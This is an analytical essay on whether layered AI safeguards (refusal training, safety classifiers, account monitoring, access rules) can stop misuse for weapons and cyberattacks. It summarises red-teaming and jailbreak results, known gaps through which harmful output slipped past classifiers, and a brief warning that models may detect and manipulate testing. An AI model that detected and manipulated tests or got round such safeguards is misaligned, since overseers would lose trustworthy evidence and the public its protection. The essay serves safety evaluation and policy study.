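# How strong are the arguments that AI safeguards prevent misuse?

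## What a misuse-safeguard argument claims

A misuse-safeguard argument makes the case that the protections around an AI model together keep the risk from malicious users acceptably low. The model declines some requests, separate software blocks others, staff watch for abusive accounts, and only vetted customers get the riskiest abilities. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on such arguments when they release a model that, without protections, could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

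A misuse-safeguard argument is one kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear, aviation and railway firms already write safety cases (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*). A safety case supports a broad claim with narrower claims, and supports those with evidence. Its writers should also list "defeaters", which are ways the evidence might fail to support a claim. For example, a developer might infer from a model's low scores on a set of hacking exercises that the model cannot help hackers. One defeater is that the exercises are not much like real hacking.

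That example is an inability argument, which claims that the model is too weak to help with misuse, so safeguards aren't needed. As recently as 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments. Once a model is strong enough to help, developers have to rely on safeguards instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts its worked example at this point.

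### The chain of claims

Put simply, the argument has five links:

1. Without safeguards, the model could give a malicious person real help towards severe harm.
2. The safeguards make that help hard to get.
3. The effort that remains puts attackers off, or exposes them while they try.
4. When somebody does get through, the developer notices and repairs the break before much harm can follow.
5. The risk left over is acceptable.

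A misuse-safeguard argument is about uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives someone beyond the other tools available. Uplift depends on who that person is. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with less than $30,000, so we can learn very little from their argument about uplift to a state weapons programme.

Evidence that the help is hard to get comes mostly from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only a specific behaviour, so an attacker with thirty different questions may have to find many of them. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues define it as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that rewrites any question so that the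 model answers as it would with no restrictions. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, an attacker can reuse it for new questions. The attacker may not have to find it themselves, since people with no harmful aim also find jailbreaks and share them.

Red-teaming does not test deterrence. It can measure how long it takes to get past a filter, but not how long a would-be poisoner would keep trying. There is better evidence for exposure. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. This is good evidence that monitoring catches some attackers, but we can't work out what share from the report, because it leaves out the attackers who weren't caught.

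A developer has to repair its safeguards before misuse causes large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues allow one month to respond to a rising risk. They call this figure an arbitrary stand-in and concede that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause such harm within days.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement, since it also depends on the model's benefits. Researchers also disagree about how far the risk can be quantified. Clymer and colleagues set a threshold for expected harm and compared an estimate with it, using what they admitted was a toy model. Goemans and colleagues preferred a threshold in words because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than the field had. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) took a similar position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. They argued that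 red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

The links can partly compensate for one another. Quick repair makes up for a filter that misses some misuse if causing harm takes weeks of work, but not if the attacker needs only a few answers.

### The layers and where they run

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, so this safeguard stays with the model wherever it is used. It sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve was still not refused. Deleting the dangerous knowledge from the model would be better, but Shah and colleagues describe this as technically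 elusive so far, and it may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical.

The other layers run on the developer's servers. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still describes a typical design from October 2024. Safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems, read the user's request and the model's answer and block what they judge harmful. The classifier that reads answers updates its score as the text appears, so it can act before the answer is complete. Slower, more compute-intensive checks follow, in which a lightweight model skims the conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. These later checks cannot take back an answer the user has already read, but they help the developer find jailbreaks and fix the safeguards. OpenAI has added classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it works, and these are also part of the system around the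 model.

Account monitoring links requests to a person. Forty odd questions about a pathogen from the same account may justify a suspension, a ban or a report to the police, even though a single one would mean little. Identity checks make it harder for that person to return under another name.

Companies use access rules to apply weaker safeguards to some users and stricter ones to others. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, while refusing a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Trusted access means weaker safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. For those users, the argument depends much more on the vetting than on the filters.

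Safeguards that run on the developer's servers, such as classifiers and account bans, work only when people use the model through those servers. They don't apply to a copy made by someone who steals the model's parameters, so developers count security against theft as part of the argument. They also don't apply to copies that people run themselves after a developer publishes the parameters.

Traffic inside the company can also miss the classifiers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported a disclosure from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic first deployed the safeguards in May 2025 but did not run the classifiers on its contractors' traffic until April 2026. According to a summary on Webull, an investors' news feed, the company fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar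 gaps elsewhere. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the danger was probably modest. Still, conversations went unfiltered for eleven months without anyone having to defeat the classifiers, and red-teaming the public product would not have found the problem.

### Which capabilities trigger the argument

Developers make this argument only for some models. They set capability levels in advance and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches them, the "if-then" principle in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy as it stood in March 2025 allowed Anthropic to release a model past the relevant threshold only with a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which the company first activated in May 2025.

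Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective 24 February 2026, moved the company from safety levels to arguments. It set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use non-novel weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and better-equipped attackers.

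Anthropic's latest policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, recommends that every developer at CB-1 make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. At CB-2, it recommends that the argument also cover well-funded and well-staffed groups. Anthropic expects to meet the CB-1 recommendation but does not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Its own plan for CB-2 is narrower than its recommendation and consists of protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, so ASL-3 remains the minimum at both thresholds.

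In February, the CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team backed by experts. Since May it has covered models that can functionally substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company terms, notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification. It looks like a substantive change, because replacing such a specialist is much harder than helping a team, so a model could have met the old test of ability and fail the new one. The harm test, however, became easier to meet, going from harm far beyond COVID-19 to harm comparable with it or worse. In August 2026, according to Webull's summary, Anthropic had not declared that its models could replace these specialists, and it rated the risk from both kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty about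 the novel kind.

OpenAI's levels are called High and Critical. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at Critical. Either of two abilities is enough for Critical in this field:

- finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and building working attacks on them, with no human involved
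- devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI said in the same post that it believed Astra's safeguards minimised the risk of severe harm enough for release. This is a misuse-safeguard argument. Companies that call their safeguards sufficient can be talking about different harms. OpenAI meant its claim to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse, whereas Anthropic's August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, an omission that the blogger thezvi called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

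### Why people call the argument mature

Misuse-safeguard arguments are regarded as the most mature safety arguments in the field, ahead of arguments that a model is not misaligned (that it will not knowingly cause harm against its developer's intent). Shah and colleagues distinguish the two problems by the adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment.

A human adversary is easier to test against. The developer can hire people to act as attackers and give them advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. A grader can detect failures by comparing the answer the red team extracted with an unprotected model's answer. The developer can then fix the vulnerability and run the same attack again soon afterwards.

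Somebody arguing that a model is not misaligned has less reliable evidence to use. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, which could make much of the key evidence suspect at the highest capability levels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but it is hard to think of a test that would settle this.

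The contrast between misuse and misalignment arguments is fair but easy to overstate. A misuse-safeguard argument also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues list this among their claims and give reasons for thinking the assumption is safe. Failures are also harder to see outside the laboratory, because successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet. And the misalignment argument is sometimes built more carefully. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes that Anthropic formalised its misalignment argument in the August report, while its argument on chemical and biological weapons is less formal.

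Misuse is easier to test for than misalignment, but that is a low bar, so "mature" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the comparison. It seems reasonable to require explicit claims, measurable evidence, known failure conditions and checking by outsiders.

A claim is explicit if it specifies the attacker, the harm, the route and the tolerable level of risk, so that a reader could tell if it turned out false. "Our safeguards are robust" specifies none of these. The CB-1 wording is much more explicit, though "significantly more likely" is still quite vague.

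Evidence is measurable if another team could run the same procedure and compare results. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the target of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined (a bug bounty pays outsiders for finding breaks). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) declared the target met in October, after the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own work, but the criterion is clear. Its evidence on what the models can do is thinner. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong critique of Anthropic's assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model, says that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three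 giving feedback on chemical weapons.

Known failure conditions are called defeaters in an ordinary safety case, because they would invalidate its argument. For safeguards against misuse, they would include a universal jailbreak that spreads faster than the developer can patch it, attackers more skilled than the red team, and traffic that never reaches the classifiers. A developer passes this test if it has said beforehand which of these would invalidate its argument and what it would do in response.

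Outside checking means that someone without a stake in the release can examine the argument and publish a verdict, even one the developer dislikes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. There has been less outside checking on weapons. The LessWrong reviewers found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked third parties to verify its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for mandatory independent testing and for outside evaluators with employee-like access. His proposal would let regulators block a release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

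## The developers' case for relying on layered safeguards

Developers who put a dangerous model behind safeguards accept that the safeguards can be broken. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that the first version of its strong protections would almost certainly have flaws. Both companies rely on defence in depth, arguing that no layer has to be perfect as long as the breaks people find are narrow or difficult and the developer detects them soon. Narrow breaks leave most of an attacker's questions unanswered, difficult ones take more time or skill than most attackers will put in, and a quick repair cuts off the model's help partway through a long project.

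A developer can estimate how much risk a model with safeguards adds, compare that with a limit it set in advance, and keep checking after release. Developers could meet this standard, whereas nobody can prove that no jailbreak exists. Because the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also tighten the filters or cut off access if the estimated risk rises. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published a safety case that works through this reasoning step by step for a hypothetical developer.

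### From red-teaming to an estimate of risk

The calculation starts with the risk that would exist without the model. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how much damage a successful attempt would do, how long they will keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend.

The experts then estimate the chance of success again, this time for someone using the model without safeguards. They can base this estimate on tests of a version that answers every request.

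Next, the developer measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know, and red-teamers try to get the guarded model to fulfil them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). This produces a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds the hours they would have lost to a ban. A separate team measures those hours by trying to get round the identity checks.

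Clymer and colleagues choose testing rules that, if wrong, should overstate the risk. The testers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

The last step combines these estimates. For any situation, the expected yearly harm is

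R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after t hours. Call the success curve p₀ without AI, p₁ with the unguarded model and p₂ with the guarded one. Red-teaming turns p₁ into p₂:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests and Q is how many an attacker makes per hour, so r/Q is the time it takes to make them when nothing is in the way. E(r) is the extra time needed to get them past the safeguards. In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, only later. The uplift is the harm calculated with p₂ minus the harm calculated with p₀. (The paper's formula for the no-AI case contains p₁, but its definitions imply p₀, so this looks like a misprint.)

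The calculation assumes, among other things, that the model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make all of them cautious.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people a year consider an attack, and that the share willing to spend t hours on it is exp(−t/100). About 37% would spend 100 hours, and 14% would spend 200. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody can succeed before a certain number of hours, and that everyone who reaches that number has the same chance of success. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

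| Situation | Hours needed | People who last that long | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 700 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 |
| Unguarded model | 200 | 135 | 5% | 6.8 |
| Guarded model | 600 | 2.5 | 5% | 0.12 |

The first row is 1,000 × exp(−7) × 0.01, and the other rows use the same formula. Without AI there is about one success a century. The unguarded model raises this to nearly seven a year. Safeguards that add 400 hours prevent 98% of those, leaving about one success every eight years. The remaining uplift is roughly 0.11 successes a year.

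In this example, an attacker who lasts 600 hours against the safeguards has the same 5% chance of success as one who lasts 200 hours with the unguarded model, but far fewer attackers last that long. Each extra 100 hours required divides the risk by about 2.7, so the safeguards can greatly reduce risk without stopping everyone.

The guarded model is still about fourteen times as risky as having no model. To cancel the uplift entirely, the safeguards would have to add about 660 hours. But the developer only has to show that the remaining uplift, multiplied by the damage a successful attempt would cause, is below its limit.

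### Keeping the estimate up to date

A risk estimate made before release soon goes out of date, because many more people look for jailbreaks once the model is available. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore keeps its red team working for as long as the model is available. The testers can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might, and the developer updates the estimate with whatever they find. If the risk approaches the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

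In the worst case, somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and evading the safeguards takes almost no effort. In the invented example, the project would take 200 hours again and the risk would climb towards 6.8 successes a year. The climb would take a while, because 200 hours is five weeks of full-time work. A person who started from nothing on the day of publication would still be working when a repair arrived a month later.

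People who were already partway through would finish sooner. Clymer and colleagues included them in a simulation of this scenario, using example settings they chose, and found that the risk took three months to cross the limit. On those settings, a developer that needs one month to respond has time to spare. This is probably the argument's most attractive feature for someone deciding on a release, since even a complete failure of the safeguards need not lead straight to disaster. However, the argument only works for slow projects.

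### The first Constitutional Classifiers

This calculation needs real measurements of how much effort evasion takes, and much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. To build the first version, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then generated examples of both kinds, and the team translated and reworded them to add variety. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

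The prototype's developers invited 405 people to test it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 took part actively. Testers were offered up to $15,000 to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from an unguarded model.

None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, the best tester answered six across all of their reports. The headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimated range. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, based partly on how much time the testers said they spent.

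Sharma and colleagues argue that getting six detailed answers out of ten is much less useful when a project has many steps and each has to work. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. At that rate, an attacker facing ten steps would get detailed answers to all of them only 0.6% of the time. Their own model, which also gives some credit for partial answers, suggests that the safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long processes. They call this model illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult.

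The prototype was too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The team then built a more practical version to guard against chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own refusal training, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But human testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the stricter prototype, so their results are weaker evidence about the version a company could use.

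### A cheaper and stronger version

Further testing showed that two separate classifiers could miss harm apparent only from the request and the answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with a single classifier that evaluates the whole exchange. This more than halved the rate of serious breaks, but the safeguards needed 50% more computing power.

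The researchers reduced the computation needed for safety checks by checking in two stages. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

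The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, to decide whether to block the answer. Since an alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive without refusing many harmless requests. In a month-long trial alongside the live service, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier.

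Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a break as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight target questions.

| Design | High-risk breaks | Red-team queries | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 |
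| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The low cost matters for the safety argument because a developer can apply the safeguard to all traffic and still have money for other layers.

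The final design also held up well in about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. The one high-risk break took 30 hours to find, and nobody got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four attacks on the oldest design had reached that level of detail on all eight, after an average of 27 hours each.

I would trust the cost figures more than the robustness ranking. The final design's rate is very uncertain because it is based on one break, and three more breaks would have made that design look worse than the first. The target questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests. The bounty also missed some attacks. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small and a larger classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

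### Anthropic's argument for a real release

Anthropic first relied on these classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why it thought it had met this standard.

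Unlike the hypothetical developer, Anthropic did not calculate a risk, because it thought nobody could put a well-grounded number on the chance of AI-assisted weapons attacks. It read the standard as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them, and it rejected stricter readings, such as a duty to block every path. Anthropic itself wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had passed. To its credit, it also published the stricter readings and its reasons for rejecting them.

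The argument depends on assumptions about the attacker. Anthropic expected someone with basic technical training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get them, that person would need a universal jailbreak that didn't make the model much less capable. When Anthropic first made its commitment, almost anyone could find and use such jailbreaks, and the company set out to change that.

Anthropic describes three lines of defence against universal jailbreaks:

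- Make them harder to find. Classifiers check requests and answers in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons.
- Notice them when somebody finds one. Slower monitors review conversations afterwards, contractors watch forums and black markets, and a bug bounty pays up to $26,000 for a report.
- Use each discovery to repair the safeguards. A language model generates many variations on the attack, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block them.

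Anthropic said it could often make small repairs in one to ten days, while fixing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. A project lasting months would leave ample time for the small repairs, but perhaps not for the longer fixes.

The developers' main evidence on how much effort evasion takes came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Their answers also tended to be worse than an unguarded model's, with lower average scores for detail on seven of the eight questions. The scores probably exaggerate the loss of quality, because the testers moved on as soon as they had a passing answer.

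Fifty hours is much less than the 400 in the invented example, where 50 hours would cut successes by only about 40%, to roughly four a year. But the average covers only the four people who finished, and leaves out the 335 who got past the first question but no further than the seventh. A novice would presumably do worse, and would risk losing the account. Anthropic's case therefore depends less on the 50 hours than on most attackers never finding a universal jailbreak and nobody giving them one.

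The system tested in the challenge also differed from the released one. It used earlier classifiers for chemical weapons, whereas the released ones were smaller, covered biological weapons and had to refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the released system might be less robust. It also said the system protected less well against attackers who need only a little help, though it thought this threat less likely.

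### The GPT-5.6 safeguards

By July 2026, OpenAI was applying the same idea to cyberattacks as well as to biological and chemical weapons. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI treated all three as High capability in both areas. Sol was its strongest model until Astra replaced it in September. Its safeguards work in roughly this order:

1. Refusal training comes first. In tests with severe biological requests, Sol avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5.
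2. Classifiers read the internal activity of Sol and Terra during an answer. If they detect a possible problem, the answer pauses while another check decides whether to block it.
3. A fast classifier looks for conversations about biology or cybersecurity and sends them to a reasoning model, which blocks high-risk answers. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.
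4. OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts and can restrict or ban them. Businesses that build on its models can label their users individually, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.
5. Vetted researchers and security staff can apply for wider access. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

OpenAI argues that these layers don't have to stop every harmful answer because serious attacks take many steps. A biological attacker would need repeated help with problems in the lab, and a useful cyber operation takes dozens or hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's work grows with each one, and the chance that they all succeed falls quickly. This is why OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

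OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for jailbreaks. The best one hardly affected Sol's abilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% normally, so developers can't count on jailbreaks making a model worse. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened them. That is good evidence that OpenAI can repair a break it knows about, but weaker evidence about unknown ones. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

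OpenAI's case for release also rests on the benefits to defenders. It believes GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so wide access helps defenders more than attackers. If this is right, the benefits may outweigh some remaining misuse, especially if defenders have only a limited time to prepare before models get better at attacking.

### How independent the layers are

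Layered safeguards are appealing because their failure rates multiply, but only if the layers fail independently. Sol's biology results show how much independence matters. Refusal training failed on 5.7% of severe requests, and the monitoring system missed 5.2% of its test cases. If those failures were independent, a request would get past both about 0.3% of the time. If the monitor missed exactly the kinds of request that the model wrongly answered, the figure could be as high as 5.2%, about seventeen times worse. The two results come from different test sets, so neither 0.3% nor 5.2% is an estimate of how much harmful help gets through.

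Attackers also look for requests that get past every layer. Getting past one layer should therefore give them little help with the next, and ideally make it harder, even when the layers make different mistakes on ordinary traffic. There is some evidence that this can happen. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect of two attacks on the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other, so an attacker who evaded the filter had to accept a less capable model. The researchers warned that the size of the loss varied a lot, and that attackers could probably find methods that reduced performance less.

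Developers try to make the layers differ. OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. Anthropic found that its probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's less often on jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. This is encouraging, but the probe is not fully independent of the classifiers. It learned from the same examples, and its labels came from another Constitutional Classifier, so the probe and the classifiers could share blind spots.

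A fault in the surrounding software can also defeat good classifiers. In the first red-teaming programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the system, which let harmful text through by sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The contractor conversations that Anthropic left unfiltered for eleven months are a larger example of the same weakness.

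Detection also has to be independent of the safeguards it checks. If a developer looks for breaks with the same classifier that let them through, it will find very few. Anthropic's slower, more powerful monitors help here, and bug-bounty hunters and people watching forums don't rely on the classifiers at all. But an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private won't claim a bounty or post on a forum, so only the developer's monitors and account reviews can reveal it.

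## Three objections to that case

Three groups object to the developers' case for different reasons. Security researchers doubt that anyone can know how strong the safeguards are. Other writers think the harm depends mostly on things outside the guarded model, such as how easily an attacker can buy dangerous DNA. Scientists and cyber defenders complain that the safeguards block work that would keep people safe.

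### Robustness claims are provisional

A red team that fails to break a safeguard learns only that it withstands the attacks they tried, so their estimate of how much effort evasion takes covers only the methods they knew. If someone discovers a quicker method a week later, the estimate is too high, and the developer could not have known that from the test results.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that another decade of research on attacking and defending AI models may produce no meaningful progress. Two of the paper's four authors, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, listed Anthropic as their employer, so the objection comes partly from within the AI industry.

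They compare defending language models with an older and much easier problem, which is building image classifiers that still work after someone makes tiny changes to a picture. In a typical version, the attacker may alter each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels the picture. The problem remains largely unsolved after about a decade of research, even though success is easy to define and a computer can search for the most damaging change.

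With language models, there is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and the attacker can type anything. Automated search works poorly on text, so developers can't look for the worst attack systematically. Grading is also unreliable, because researchers often use a language model as the grader, and a filter that resembles the grader can get a near-perfect score while missing the same attacks the grader misses.

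One part of this argument is out of date. Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found better attacks than automated methods did, but Anthropic said in October 2026 that its automated system had matched its bug-bounty participants. Even so, a system that matches the best human testers could miss the worst attack.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered safeguards have protected users, but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test properly. They think developers have made progress against average attacks but very little against the worst ones. The worst attacks matter most for catastrophic misuse, because one person can find a method and many others can copy it.

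Government testers are more hopeful. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described two years of attacking models for the UK AI Security Institute, during which his team broke every model it tried. He still called the progress real, because one model took about ten minutes to break and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. He credited this mainly to companies' spending on particular safeguards rather than to smarter models. The same model could be far easier to break on subjects where the company had spent less. His team's attacks also became more sophisticated whenever the defences improved, and he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it".

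Anthropic concedes much of this. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strict safeguards, and three days later the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it suspected that no developer can achieve perfect jailbreak resistance today, and that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It again answers with defence in depth, which aims to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce.

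This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection but a weaker one to Rando and colleagues, because "very expensive" is also a claim about robustness and rests on the same tests. Monitoring and repair depend less on those tests, since a developer can respond to an attack it failed to predict. If the objection is right, developers should rely more on detection and less on how many hours their red team spent.

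### The guarded model may not determine the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, that a safeguard could resist every jailbreak and still fail to prevent misuse. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or file. The email itself reads like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is in the link or attachment, which the model has no access to, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

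They find the same problem in biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about bioengineering in general. The problem also applies to disinformation, because someone can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. Since none of this requires a jailbreak, fixing jailbreaks wouldn't stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful regardless of how anyone uses it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

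Their argument works best against refusal training and filters that judge one request at a time. It is weaker against account monitoring, which they consider much easier because an investigator can review hundreds of requests together and may have evidence from an actual attack. They add that fear of suspension or prosecution might deter some people. So they accept one of the developers' layers of protection, although they complained in 2024 that companies published too little to show how well it worked.

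Attackers can also combine tools from several companies. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosive devices. A company that monitors only its own service would see only part of such a project.

Other available models also change what uplift means. In the invented example from the previous section, an attack takes 200 hours with the unguarded model and 600 with the guarded one. If anyone could download a different model that cut the time to 300 hours, with the same 5% chance of success, attackers would use that model and about 2.5 attacks a year would succeed. The guarded model would add no uplift, but its safeguards would still be useful, because without them 6.8 attacks a year would succeed. If the downloadable model improved until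 an attack took only 200 hours with it too, the safeguards would prevent nothing. The developer could still truthfully report zero uplift, even though 6.8 attacks a year would succeed.

Developers accept the principle behind this objection. Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks measures how much an attacker gains over existing tools, so a jailbreak that reveals a flaw every scanner already detects scores zero. The dispute is about how far ahead the guarded models are and how long they will stay ahead.

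#### Physical defences

Some biosecurity writers would put more effort into blocking the physical steps of an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step". An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She assumes people can get round any single measure, so she wants obstacles at every stage. Her team's strategy combines controls on information and materials with early detection and the ability to respond to an attack and trace who did it.

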